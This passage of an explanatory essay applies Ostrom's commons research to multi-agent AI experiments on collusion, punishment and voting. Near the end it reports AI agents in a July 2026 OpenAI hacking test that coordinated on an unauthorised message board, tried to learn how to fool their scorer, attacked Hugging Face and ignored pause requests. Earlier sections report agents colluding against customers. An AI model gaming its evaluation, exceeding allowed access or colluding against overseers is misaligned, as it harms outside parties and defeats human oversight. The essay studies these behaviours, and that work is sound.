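An offender who thinks further ahead may stop sooner. Suppose he expects to break a rule once in later years through no fault of his own, again with an even chance of detection. With a clean record, he would get a warning at worst. With one earlier catch, his expected penalty for that lapse would be 2.5, and with two it would be 10. If he keeps cheating after his first catch, he gains 3 on average before the second but adds 7.5 to the expected penalty for the later lapse. So he stops after the first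 catch to keep the lower penalty available, which means two offences on average instead of four. Farmers who expect to work the same land for decades have this reason to follow the rules, but an agent that exists for a single task does not.

### When four offences are too many

If the neighbours lose 6 from each theft, they lose 24 before the short-sighted offender stops. A village might well accept that loss to avoid alienating everyone who makes a mistake, but the trade-off is much worse when the damage builds up.

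*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulated lake where language-model agents fish. The stock regrows after each harvest, but if a harvest leaves too little, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything from then on. Suppose the lake can hold 100 tonnes, the fishery collapses if less than 20 tonnes remain after a harvest, and a remaining stock of *P* tonnes grows by *P*(1 − *P*/100). Five agents who take 5 tonnes each from a stock of 75 leave 50, which grows back to 75. If one of them takes 15 tonnes a season instead, the next two seasons start with 64 and about 50 tonnes. The third harvest leaves less than 15 tonnes, so the fishery collapses.

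The ladder above would stop the overfisher in time only if the monitors caught both of the first two offences, which happens one time in four. Even then, the others would have to fish less for a while to let the stock recover. Penalties can safely start low only if the resource can survive the offences that occur before they become heavy enough to stop the offender.

Ostrom recognised that some situations call for complete compliance. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, even the guards were tempted to break the dikes and take water, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night, watching one another, until the emergency was over. This made detection almost certain, which in the table above reduces the number of offences from four to one. Even one offence is too many if it does irreparable damage, as leaking a private database would.

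### Evidence on grading among people

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies of Ostrom's principles and coded 77 cases from them. Only 36 cases had enough information to compare success rates with and without graduated sanctions. Of the 20 communities with graduated sanctions, 13 managed their resource successfully, compared with 4 of the 16 without them. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.019). But success was much more strongly linked to having monitors who were users themselves or answered to users. Of the 28 communities with such monitors, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 without them.

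The comparison cannot show whether the grading made the difference, because a community without graduated sanctions may have had flat fines or no penalties at all. Enforcement also mattered. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, all had a graduated scale on paper, but only the one that strictly applied it managed its forest well. A few of the studies doubted that penalties were necessary where social ties were strong. In the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred to spend their time negotiating agreement over water, and the village that seemed to cooperate best was also known for its good harvests and cheerful social gatherings.

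In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) recoded 69 of these cases using 11 conditions derived from the eight principles. Successful communities met 8.7 of the 11 on average and failed ones 4.3, and every community that met at least 10 succeeded. Baggio and colleagues concluded that the presence or absence of any single principle reveals very little. The two conditions that mattered for every kind of resource were rules that suit local conditions and a fair match between what users put in and what they take out. Graduated sanctions were not among them, though information on sanctions was missing in 30% of the cases, more than for any other condition. These findings weaken the case for using graduated sanctions without Ostrom's other principles.

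Theoretical models give mixed support for graduated sanctions. Iwasa and Lee (2013) state their conclusion in their title, *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*. That fits the example of the 90 honest irrigators and 10 cheats, because a person's record helps to identify cheats only if people differ in how often they offend. In *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, Shimao and Nakamaru (2013) simulated a game in which players can punish those who contribute too little. Graduated punishment promoted more cooperation when players met at random, but strict punishment did better when they dealt only with neighbours. The second result is hard to reconcile with Ostrom's cases, in which farmers dealt with the same neighbours all their lives. However, the simulations based punishment on how far a player fell short and ignored past offences.

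The most direct test is a laboratory experiment by van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*. Participants shared a resource and could punish one another, either strictly or according to the offender's history. Graduated sanctioning was more effective in the long term, which makes sense because penalties that rise with repeat offences take time to become severe. Ostrom's followers also expect people to cooperate more under penalties they have chosen themselves, because they see those penalties as more legitimate. The experiment only partly supported this.

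Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, provide the best evidence against leniency. They had people play a contribution game, then put them in groups of four with others who had been about as cooperative. In each round, players received 10 units and chose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and shared it equally, so each unit a player put in returned only half a unit to that player. Players could also spend 1 unit to check another player at random, and catching a cheat earned them 3 units and triggered an automatic fine.

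When the experimenters required high contributions and set high fines, both kinds of group generally complied and did well. Keeping all 10 units gains a player 5. If all three other players check, they catch him about 70% of the time, so a fine above roughly 7 makes cheating unprofitable on average. Under milder rules, both kinds of group did worse, and the uncooperative groups did worst. Yet when players could vote on the rules, the uncooperative groups more often voted down stricter ones.

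The fines in the experiment did not rise with repeated offenses, so it compares harsh rules with mild ones but does not test graduated penalties. It does suggest that starting with mild penalties is ineffective when most of the group will cheat whenever they can. The same might be true of AI agents that pursue their own tasks at one another's expense. The problem with voting is easier to avoid with agents, because an operator can impose strict rules without asking them.

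In the commons that lasted, a warning was often part of a wider effort to repair relations. Enforcers and offenders explained themselves at hearings, and penalties followed only if the offences continued. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues tested whether these practices can be taught, using 288 students who managed a simulated resource for real money. Some groups began with no penalties, some could both talk and punish, and some could punish but not talk, which was meant to produce abuse. Half of the groups then received guidance on discussing whether and why to use penalties. The guided groups learned from the earlier failures and built more coordinated systems of punishment, which improved cooperation. Unguided groups tended to keep their initial misconceptions, and some gave up on enforcement. The guidance covered several practices at once, so the effect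 of warnings alone remains unknown.

### A ladder for language-model agents

*Institutional AI* reports a large test of a penalty ladder on language-model agents. In each run, two agents managed competing firms that sold the same two products. Every round, each agent decided how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total supply rose. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that agents in this game came to divide the market, each specialising in one product, without being told to or being able to talk to each other.

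The new experiment used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which made six pairings. Each pairing completed 15 runs under each of three sets of rules, or 90 runs per set. Under the first set, the firms pursued profit. The second added a written ban on collusion to their instructions. Under the third, a computer program monitored the market and punished signs of collusion.

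The program's first step was a public warning, which cost the firm nothing. Fines came next, at 35%, 75% and finally 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. The last step was suspension, which shut the firm out of the market for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Firms could also move back down the scale, because warnings and suspensions expired and two rounds of healthier competition earned a firm a credit it could use to lower its fine by one level. Agents could know they had a record only because they kept notes between rounds and every prompt included their status and how to improve it.

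| Result | No rules against collusion | Written prohibition | Penalty ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level of collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The ladder reduced the average level of collusion in all six pairings, though every run still showed at least mild collusion. The written prohibition alone had no reliable effect, and when GPT-5 Mini played against itself, the average rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

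The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended firms only 12 times. It refused another 244 suspensions because the suspicious behaviour had not lasted long enough. Firms received nearly five fines per run, so the threat of a fine was often not enough to deter them. One possible reason, based on the deterrence condition, is that collusion can be profitable despite the fines. If a fine of 35% is certain, collusion is still profitable when it raises profit by more than 54%. If the chance of the fine is one half, a rise of just over 21% is enough. The first penalty also took effect only around the fifth round on average, which gave firms some time to profit from collusion first.

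The drop in collusion is large, but the experiment's measure may overstate the ladder's effect. The program looked for firms that specialised in one product and for products dominated by one firm, and the researchers used the same two patterns to score the results. Agents could therefore have learned to avoid these patterns while limiting competition in another way. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents might game fixed thresholds. The main comparison also did not include a flat fine, so the results show that a ladder with real penalties works better than a written rule, but not whether the gradual rise helped.

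The market also differs from a commons in that colluding firms cooperate at their customers' expense, while overfishers fail to cooperate. The experiment is closer to the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents worked together against an outside company, than to a village of competing irrigators. In Ostrom's villages, the users or their own officials imposed the penalties, while in the experiment a central program did all the monitoring and punishing. The experiment therefore tests a rising scale of penalties, but not whether agents would police one another.

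### Returning the catch

In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a second test from 2026, the agents imposed the penalties themselves. They shared a simulated fishery with one greedy outsider, who caused cooperation to collapse and the fish to run out within two or three rounds, despite social pressure. The researchers then gave the group a formal power: if a majority voted to punish an agent, its catch was immediately returned to the water. This improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models, with eight repetitions of the experiment. Expelling the outsider and returning the catch after a delay were both less effective.

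The deterrence condition implies that restitution is a weak penalty, because an offender who loses only what he took still profits on average unless detection is certain. If the group catches him half the time, he keeps half of his gains on average. But restitution can restore the stock even if it doesn't deter him. In the lake described earlier, the overfisher took 15 tonnes and the other four took 20 between them. If the group puts the 15 tonnes back at once, the next season opens with almost 80 tonnes instead of 64.

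This may explain why expulsion worked less well. An outsider that can empty the lake in two or three rounds does much of the damage in the first, and expelling it leaves the others with a depleted stock. Two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, restrained the outsider partly through conversation. The paper attributes the formal vote's success to the fact that it works even on an agent that ignores what others say. But a vote needs an honest majority, and the experiment had only one troublemaker.

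Ostrom also listed the recovery of stolen goods as a benefit of catching an offender. The Japanese villages confiscated an offender's illegal harvest, tools and horses, and he had to pay a fine to get the tools and horses back. But a village could not put cut grass back on the mountain, and a real fishery cannot return dead fish to the stock as a simulation can.

Some of what AI agents take is easier to give back. An operator can cancel an agent's reservation for processors it has not yet used, reverse a payment or withdraw access. The operator cannot recover processor time that the agent has already used. It could deduct the same amount from the agent's next allowance, but delayed restitution worked less well in the fishery.

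## Who pays the cost of punishing, among people and among AI agents

Penalties work only if somebody imposes them. Punishing, like watching a canal, benefits everyone, but the person who does it loses something, such as a neighbour's goodwill. Second-order free riding means benefiting from the order that others maintain by punishing, without helping to punish. Many villages avoided this problem by paying guards or letting them keep part of the fines. Experimenters have removed such rewards to test whether people, and more recently language-model agents, will punish at a loss to themselves.

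### Why each member leaves the punishing to the others

Economists study the problem with contribution games like the one Eriksson and Strimling used. In a common version, four people each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so it earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the person who put it in. If all four put in everything, each finishes with 32 tokens. If one keeps her 20 and the others still put in everything, she finishes with 44 and they each finish with 24.

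Suppose members can then pay to punish, and each token they spend takes three from the offender. The free rider gained 12 tokens by keeping hers, so a penalty of 15 would more than cancel her gain. Suppose also that one member spends the 5 tokens needed to impose it, and the free rider then contributes everything in the next round to avoid another penalty. The table adds up the two rounds.

| | Free rider | Member who could punish | Each of the other two |
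|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 88 | 48 | 48 |
| One member pays for the whole penalty | 61 | 51 | 56 |

The member who punishes ends up 3 tokens better off than if nobody had punished. But the two who don't punish gain 8 each, so all three would rather wait for someone else to do it, and if they all wait, they stay at 48. In the last round, or among strangers who will never meet again, punishing costs 5 tokens and earns nothing back. If everyone is selfish and knows this, the threat of punishment is not credible and nobody contributes. The group could punish members who fail to punish, but that would also cost tokens, so the same problem would recur.

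### What gets people to punish

Many people punish even when they gain nothing by it. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, tested 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents. In one of their games, an onlooker could pay to punish a person who had treated someone else unfairly. They found costly punishment in all 15 populations, but far more in some than in others.

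Willingness to punish doesn't guarantee that a group will be better off. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had groups of eight share a simulated resource whose return per token fell as the group invested more. Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine one another, and some could do both.

| What the group could do | Approximate share of the greatest possible yield, after the cost of fines |
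|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 20% |
| Fine but not talk | 10% |
| Talk repeatedly but not fine | 70% |
| Talk, and choose to adopt fines | 90% |

Fines alone reduced overuse, but participants spent so much on fining one another that they finished poorer than groups with no fines. Talk probably helped because a group that has agreed on a limit knows what counts as an offence, and anyone fined knows why. Without an agreement, a fine can look like an attack and provoke retaliation. However, the groups in the last row chose to use fines, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

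When one person has the job of punishing, the others no longer wait for someone else to do it, provided that they accept that person's authority. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tested this in 2011 with Ugandan farmers. The farmers contributed more when a single monitor could punish, and still more when they had elected the monitor than when a lottery had chosen one.

Some people pay to punish high contributors. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the contribution game with comparable groups of participants in 16 places. In some places people punished only those who gave little, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, which sometimes cancelled out the benefit of having punishment. *Anti-social Punishment*, an essay on the study, lists seven cities where contributions stayed about the same throughout: Minsk, Samara, Dnipropetrovsk,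 Muscat, Istanbul, Riyadh and Athens.

Revenge is one likely reason for this antisocial punishment, since a free rider who has lost tokens may hit back at the people she suspects of taking them. Herrmann and colleagues found more of it in countries where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law are weak. The study covered only 16 places, so it is hard to separate those two influences from other differences between countries. It does show that a group can have many members who are willing to punish and still gain nothing from the punishment.

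### Agents with nothing but words

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource, and research on the subject grew quickly from there. In its fishery, five agents fish once a month in a lake that works like the bay described earlier. They choose their catches privately, then see who took what and discuss it. Piatti and colleagues also built a pasture and a river with the same arithmetic, and tested 15 models on all three.

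GPT-4o sustained the resource for the full 12 months most often, in 53.3% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%, while small models such as Llama-3-8B never sustained it past the first month. The top three were among the leading models of early 2024, but all are far behind the best of late 2026.

In GovSim, agents could punish one another only through what they said, and they rarely did. In the conversations of the more successful models, excuses and punishment together made up about 1% of the remarks. Most of the talk was negotiation and information sharing. When Piatti and colleagues stopped four of the better models from talking, overuse rose by 22%. In the 1992 experiment, people likewise achieved most of the possible gains through talk alone.

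Talk was less reliable against a self-interested agent. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and cut back after the others talked to it. But the survival rate across all runs fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of only three runs with 15 in each condition.

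Some of these results no longer hold for newer models. Silverio et al. (2026) repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility Study* and found that recent small models, notably DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could sustain the resource. They also re-examined a prompt stating that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. The prompt had helped the original agents survive four months longer on average, which Piatti and colleagues attributed to the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Silverio et al. concluded that most of the benefit came from stating the limit. An agent that overfishes may have miscalculated how much it can take, in which case telling it the limit will do more good than punishing it.

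### Agents that can pay to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 2006 human experiment by Gürerk and colleagues for AI agents. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group whose members could not, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to take three from another member or give another member one. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so none of them could build a reputation.

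People in the original experiment often started in the group without sanctions, but nearly all had moved to the group with sanctions by the end. The models varied much more. The lower part of the table lists reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Players | Choices of the group with sanctions | Average contribution out of 20 | Punishments for every reward |
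|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9% in the final rounds | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
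| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

On average, the reasoning models contributed less, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe them as free riders. That description fits o1-mini, which gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, and o1-preview, which did so in 51%. It fits o3-mini less well. At medium reasoning, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and never gave 5 tokens or fewer, but it kept giving around half its tokens whatever the others did. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning come from a single run each.

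An agent that joins the group with sanctions may still not pay for enforcement. Members received tokens to spend on punishing and rewarding, but they could keep any they didn't use. An agent could therefore benefit from the threat of punishment while leaving the punishing to others, which is second-order free riding. GPT-4o chose this group almost every time but punished hardly anyone.

All the models preferred rewards, whereas people mostly punished. A reward costs the giver one token and gives the receiver one, so agents that reward each other equally lose nothing. Rewards may encourage contributors, but they take nothing away from an agent that has decided to contribute nothing. The most cooperative models had few free riders to deal with, so their success is weak evidence of how they would treat a determined free rider.

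*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) examined whom agents punish, using six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played the contribution game described above for ten rounds, with and without the option of spending a token to take three from another member.

| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Who received more punishment |
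|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | Little difference |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | Little difference |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised final contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. It slightly lowered them for every size of Qwen model. Three of the models punished generous agents, and Teo suggests that they were punishing whoever stood out. Revenge does not explain this, because agents that had just lost tokens were no more likely to punish in the next round. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters also punished generous agents in the first round, before any agent had anything to avenge.

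Teo acknowledges that the pattern is shaky. It changed with the size of the model and with the word the prompt used for the penalty. The 14-billion-parameter model's final contribution was 5.9 when the prompt used "points" and 10.7 when it used "punishment", although the cost and effect of the penalty were the same. Teo's software also counted answers it couldn't parse as decisions not to punish. The experiment is a good reason not to give small models the power to punish without testing them first, but it is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are several generations newer and much larger.

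Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, combined costly punishment with a group vote. Their agents shared a fishery but had to work out for themselves how effort and penalties affected their earnings. Each round had four steps:

1. Each agent chose how hard to fish, and used up part of its catch to live on.
2. It saw what a few others had done and could pay to punish one of them.
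3. It learned how well others were doing and could change its own approach.
4. All the agents proposed rules in plain language and voted for one, which the simulation announced to everybody for the next round.

Gupta and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-32B in groups that started out selfish, altruistic or mixed. A run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed. When the fish grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than every other model and often reached the limit. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds, because they settled on cautious rules and kept to them. Some smaller models that started out altruistic starved while there were still fish to catch. When the fish grew back slowly, the models differed much less, though the larger ones did better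 if they started out altruistic.

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so its success in the fishery is evidence against the idea that reasoning in general makes agents free ride. In the contribution game, free riding brings an immediate gain, which a player can work out from the rules. In the fishery, however, an agent that reasons about the future can see that restraint keeps it alive.

Gupta and colleagues then removed learning from others, voting, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, and groups that could only learn from others lasted 18. Groups that could only vote lasted 27, and the ones among them that started out selfish lasted 38. Voting helped some models more than others. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted about 17 rounds, compared with 32 for the other models in this test.

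The study removed punishment only in a simulation of simple agents that followed fixed rules, not in the runs with language models. In that simulation, cooperation collapsed faster once punishment stopped. The study therefore supports voting on a shared rule, but doesn't show whether punishment by the language-model agents helped. In the restitution experiment, where penalties clearly helped, a majority vote imposed them and no single agent had to act alone.

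### Agents that vote on their own laws

When a computer enforces a law, no agent has to punish anyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adds such laws to GovSim's fishery and calls the result GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents fish, discuss what to do and propose laws written as short programs. The simulation tests each law on a copy of the fishery and returns faulty ones for repair. The agents then vote after seeing a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it. It can limit catches, take back part of an excessive catch, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group.

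Each agent needs 7 tonnes of fish a round. One that falls short uses its savings, and if these run out, it starves and leaves the game for good. Rehm varied how many fish the lake could hold over 12 rounds. In the plentiful version, the lake could supply 50 tonnes a round and the five agents needed 35. In the tight version, the supply fell to 32.5 tonnes, and all five could survive only if they saved the early surplus. In the fatal version, it fell to 28 tonnes, enough for four agents but not five.

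Rehm tested two models from each of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral's Small 4 and Large 3. Each model played five times under every condition, for a total of 40 runs per condition.

| Lake | Runs that lasted 12 rounds with no starvation, without laws | The same, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 52.5% | 75.0% |
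| Tight | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | 0% | 2.5% |

With laws, nine more of the 40 runs in the plentiful lake succeeded. This difference is significant on its own (*p* = 0.035), but not after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (*p* = 0.211). Five of the eight models did better with laws. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved most, from no successful runs to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. Laws made no significant difference in the tight and fatal lakes.

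The agents in the fatal lake proposed 118 laws that would have removed particular agents at once and could have saved most of the group, but passed only two. Ninety-one of these laws would have removed at least two agents, often including the proposer. Agents that would have been removed voted in favour 6% of the time, and those that would have stayed did so 18% of the time. Only one of the 91 passed, in a group of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. It removed four of them, three of whom voted for it, and produced the only run in that condition to finish without starvation.

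Rehm tried three changes in the fatal lake. Letting the models reason at length raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, but the group shrank in every successful run. Adding a shared reserve of 100 tonnes also raised the rate to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members because the agents voted to share out the reserve. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the rate to only 15%, which was not a significant improvement. The reserve made expulsion mostly unnecessary, but only three of the eight models used it well enough to succeed.

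To find out why expulsion laws failed, Rehm took one that a group had passed and held new votes on two versions of it. The law limited catches when fish were scarce and removed any agent whose last catch and savings totaled less than it needed to survive. One version took effect immediately, and its ballot named the agent that would be removed. The other took effect only if the stock fell to 10 tonnes, so its ballot listed no immediate effects. The agents approved the first version 8% of the time and the second 55% of the time.

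Those two ballots differ in timing and in whether they name the victim. Rehm separated the two in a follow-up with all four combinations.

| | Removal at once | Removal only if the stock falls to 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot does not name the agent | 15% | 55% |
| Ballot names the agent | 9% | 33% |

Timing made a bigger difference than naming, which mattered mainly when the agent named was the one voting. When the removal was in the future, naming the voter cut approval from 54% to 15%, while naming another agent cut it only from 56% to 51%.

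Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, and the gap remained when Rehm showed them the law's full code, so they had not overlooked what the delayed law would do. But the two versions differ in effect, since the delayed one may never remove anybody. In the main runs, groups passed 66 laws with delayed removals, and an agent later lost its place in only 24 of those cases. A voter could reasonably accept expulsion as a last resort but oppose immediate expulsion.

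These votes also differ from punishment in Ostrom's villages because the law removes an agent for catching too little, 5 tonnes when it needed 7, rather than for taking too much. Agents that refuse to expel one that fell short might still be willing to expel one that took more than its share.

Another of Rehm's tests supports that reading. He ran 5,760 votes on a simpler law, which removed one named agent, and varied the note added to the prompt. With no note, agents voted to remove another agent half the time. When a note said that removal required a documented offence, public evidence and an earlier warning, approval fell to 22.5%, because the case met none of those conditions. A note saying that the removed agent would not survive lowered approval only to about 40%. The agents gave more weight to fair procedure than to the harm, which is encouraging for graduated sanctions, where a warning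 comes first.

Automatic laws are also limited because whoever writes them cannot foresee every situation. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) proves that some loss is unavoidable among self-interested agents when rules cannot distinguish between situations that call for different actions. The proof assumes that, in some of those situations, no available rule makes the best outcome stable for selfish agents. The loss follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the strength of the argument depends on how common such situations are. In the paper's GovSim experiments, agents that also valued others' welfare survived more often than selfish ones under every type of contract. This suggests that both institutions and the agents' own dispositions contribute to survival.

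### A trait of the model or an effect of the ballot

The evidence suggests that willingness to punish is not a stable trait of a model, so an operator probably can't measure it once, choose a suitable model and rely on it. Some other differences between models do seem stable, including how much agents contribute and which rules they favour. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs and wording of their game for two models, Llama-3.3-70B kept cooperating and o1-mini kept free riding. Gupta and colleagues found that the norms agents ended up with depended more on the model than on whether the group had started out selfish or altruistic.

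Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the effect most clearly, rejecting Rehm's expulsion law on all 60 ballots that named the victim and approving it on all 60 that postponed the removal. Either set of ballots alone would have been misleading about the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from no approvals to one in three, and GPT-5.4 Nano rejected nearly everything in both versions. The size of the effect varied, but the votes of seven of the eight models shifted in the same direction.

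Notes added to the prompt produced the largest swing in votes in Rehm's experiments. In the fatal lake, 34% of voters accepted their own removal with no added note, 91% with a note praising sacrifice for the community, and 2.5% with a note telling them to put their own survival first. This may show little more than obedience, because the notes told the agents what to want, and the note praising sacrifice also promised a reward. The effect of delaying the removal is better evidence, because the delay changed the votes without any instruction about what to value.

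On present evidence, agents' willingness to punish depends mostly on the prompt, the ballot and the game, and how much each matters varies by model. Circumstances also affect how people punish. In the 1992 experiment, how well participants used fines depended on whether they could talk first. However, an operator can rewrite an agent's instructions between rounds.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Rehm's models are the most recent, but most are small or mid-sized and all are well behind those two. Stronger models should make fewer mistakes about how many fish they can take without depleting a lake. It is less clear that they would vote differently, because Rehm's agents wrote laws that would have saved some of them and then rejected those laws.

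An operator who relies on agents to vote for penalties should therefore test the exact ballot they will see, and repeat the test whenever the model or the wording changes. It would also help if the ballot stated both what a law would do immediately and what it could do later. Otherwise, an agent that wanted to get rid of its rivals could write a law that removes nobody today but could remove them later. The agent would not have to name them, since 98% of the removal laws in Rehm's runs named no one in their code and selected agents by a general rule.

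## Agents that cover for one another

Ostrom's arrangement relies on people wanting to stop the offences they see. In the commons that lasted, they usually did, because the monitors were users themselves or answered to users. For example, the Filipino officials had fields at the end of the canal, and Valencia's farmers could remove the syndic.

*The System of Administrative and Political Corruption* (Wade 1982) describes canals in South India where neither safeguard worked. The government engineers who controlled the canals took money from farmers who wanted water and from contractors who wanted work. They passed part of it on to their superiors and to politicians, who influenced which posts the engineers got. The engineers did not depend on the canals for their own crops, and the people who should have disciplined them shared the proceeds. Another layer of inspectors might only have added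 more people to bribe. Wade thought this system was an important reason the canals served farmers so badly.

Having users monitor one another works only when the offence hurts the users themselves. When agents take from outsiders to benefit their own group, the monitors inside that group share in the gains and have little reason to report the offence.

### Rivals that report one another

*Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023), a summary of David Brin's essay for Wired, proposes making AI agents rivals. Brin would treat AIs as individuals with lasting identities, each responsible for what it does. People could then reward an AI for reporting another's misconduct, and each AI would have a reputation to lose. He argues that most experts instead imagine AI as a slave to a corporation, a blob that spreads everywhere, or a single ruler like Skynet in the *Terminator* films, and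 he thinks all three would end in disaster.

Brin calls this reciprocal accountability. In *Anticipating Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that rules from priests or anyone else did little to restrain the powerful for most of history, until ordinary citizens gained practical ways to hold them to account. He expects rules programmed into AI to fail in the same way. The proposal also has a practical advantage, since an AI may be able to follow what another AI is doing when a human inspector cannot.

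However, rivalry among people usually rests on a conflict of interest. Opposing lawyers have different clients, and competing firms want the same customers. Two copies of one model have no such conflict unless somebody creates it. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, warn that agents based on the same model are more likely to settle on the same strategy, which makes unspoken collusion easier. They cite work by Keppo and colleagues in which having more agents and more varied algorithms each reduced collusion among language-model agents.

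Copies may also share blind spots. If a model does not recognise some act as an offence, a second copy that honestly tries to check the first will probably miss it too, and no reward for reporting will help. This does not refute Brin's proposal, which calls for a variety of AIs, but an operator that runs thousands of copies of one model, often the simplest option, lacks that variety. Variety does not guarantee rivalry either, since agents built on different companies' models still colluded in the market experiment described earlier.

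### How the agents of July 2026 organised themselves

The intrusion into Hugging Face shows what can happen when most of the agents share a model. The most detailed account of their conduct is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

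OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board that one of the agents had improvised. Roughly 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one unreleased research model, and almost all the rest were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Most wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed it would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version didn't check for this.

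The agents quickly divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. During the attack, other coordinators assigned agents to separate "lanes".

The agents also developed rules for shared tools and files. An agent could own a file, and others could post HOLD to ask everyone to wait, VETO to block a proposal or GO to approve it. Once, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated because only the owner was allowed to write to that location. It looked up what the group had done before, announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. The owner later thanked it.

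A village might have handled the problem much the same way. Other cases went less well. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead. Some agents ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages to prove who had sent them, and at least 19 published the keys to check their signatures. So the agents created something like the lasting identities that Brin wants, and used them to make approvals within the group more trustworthy.

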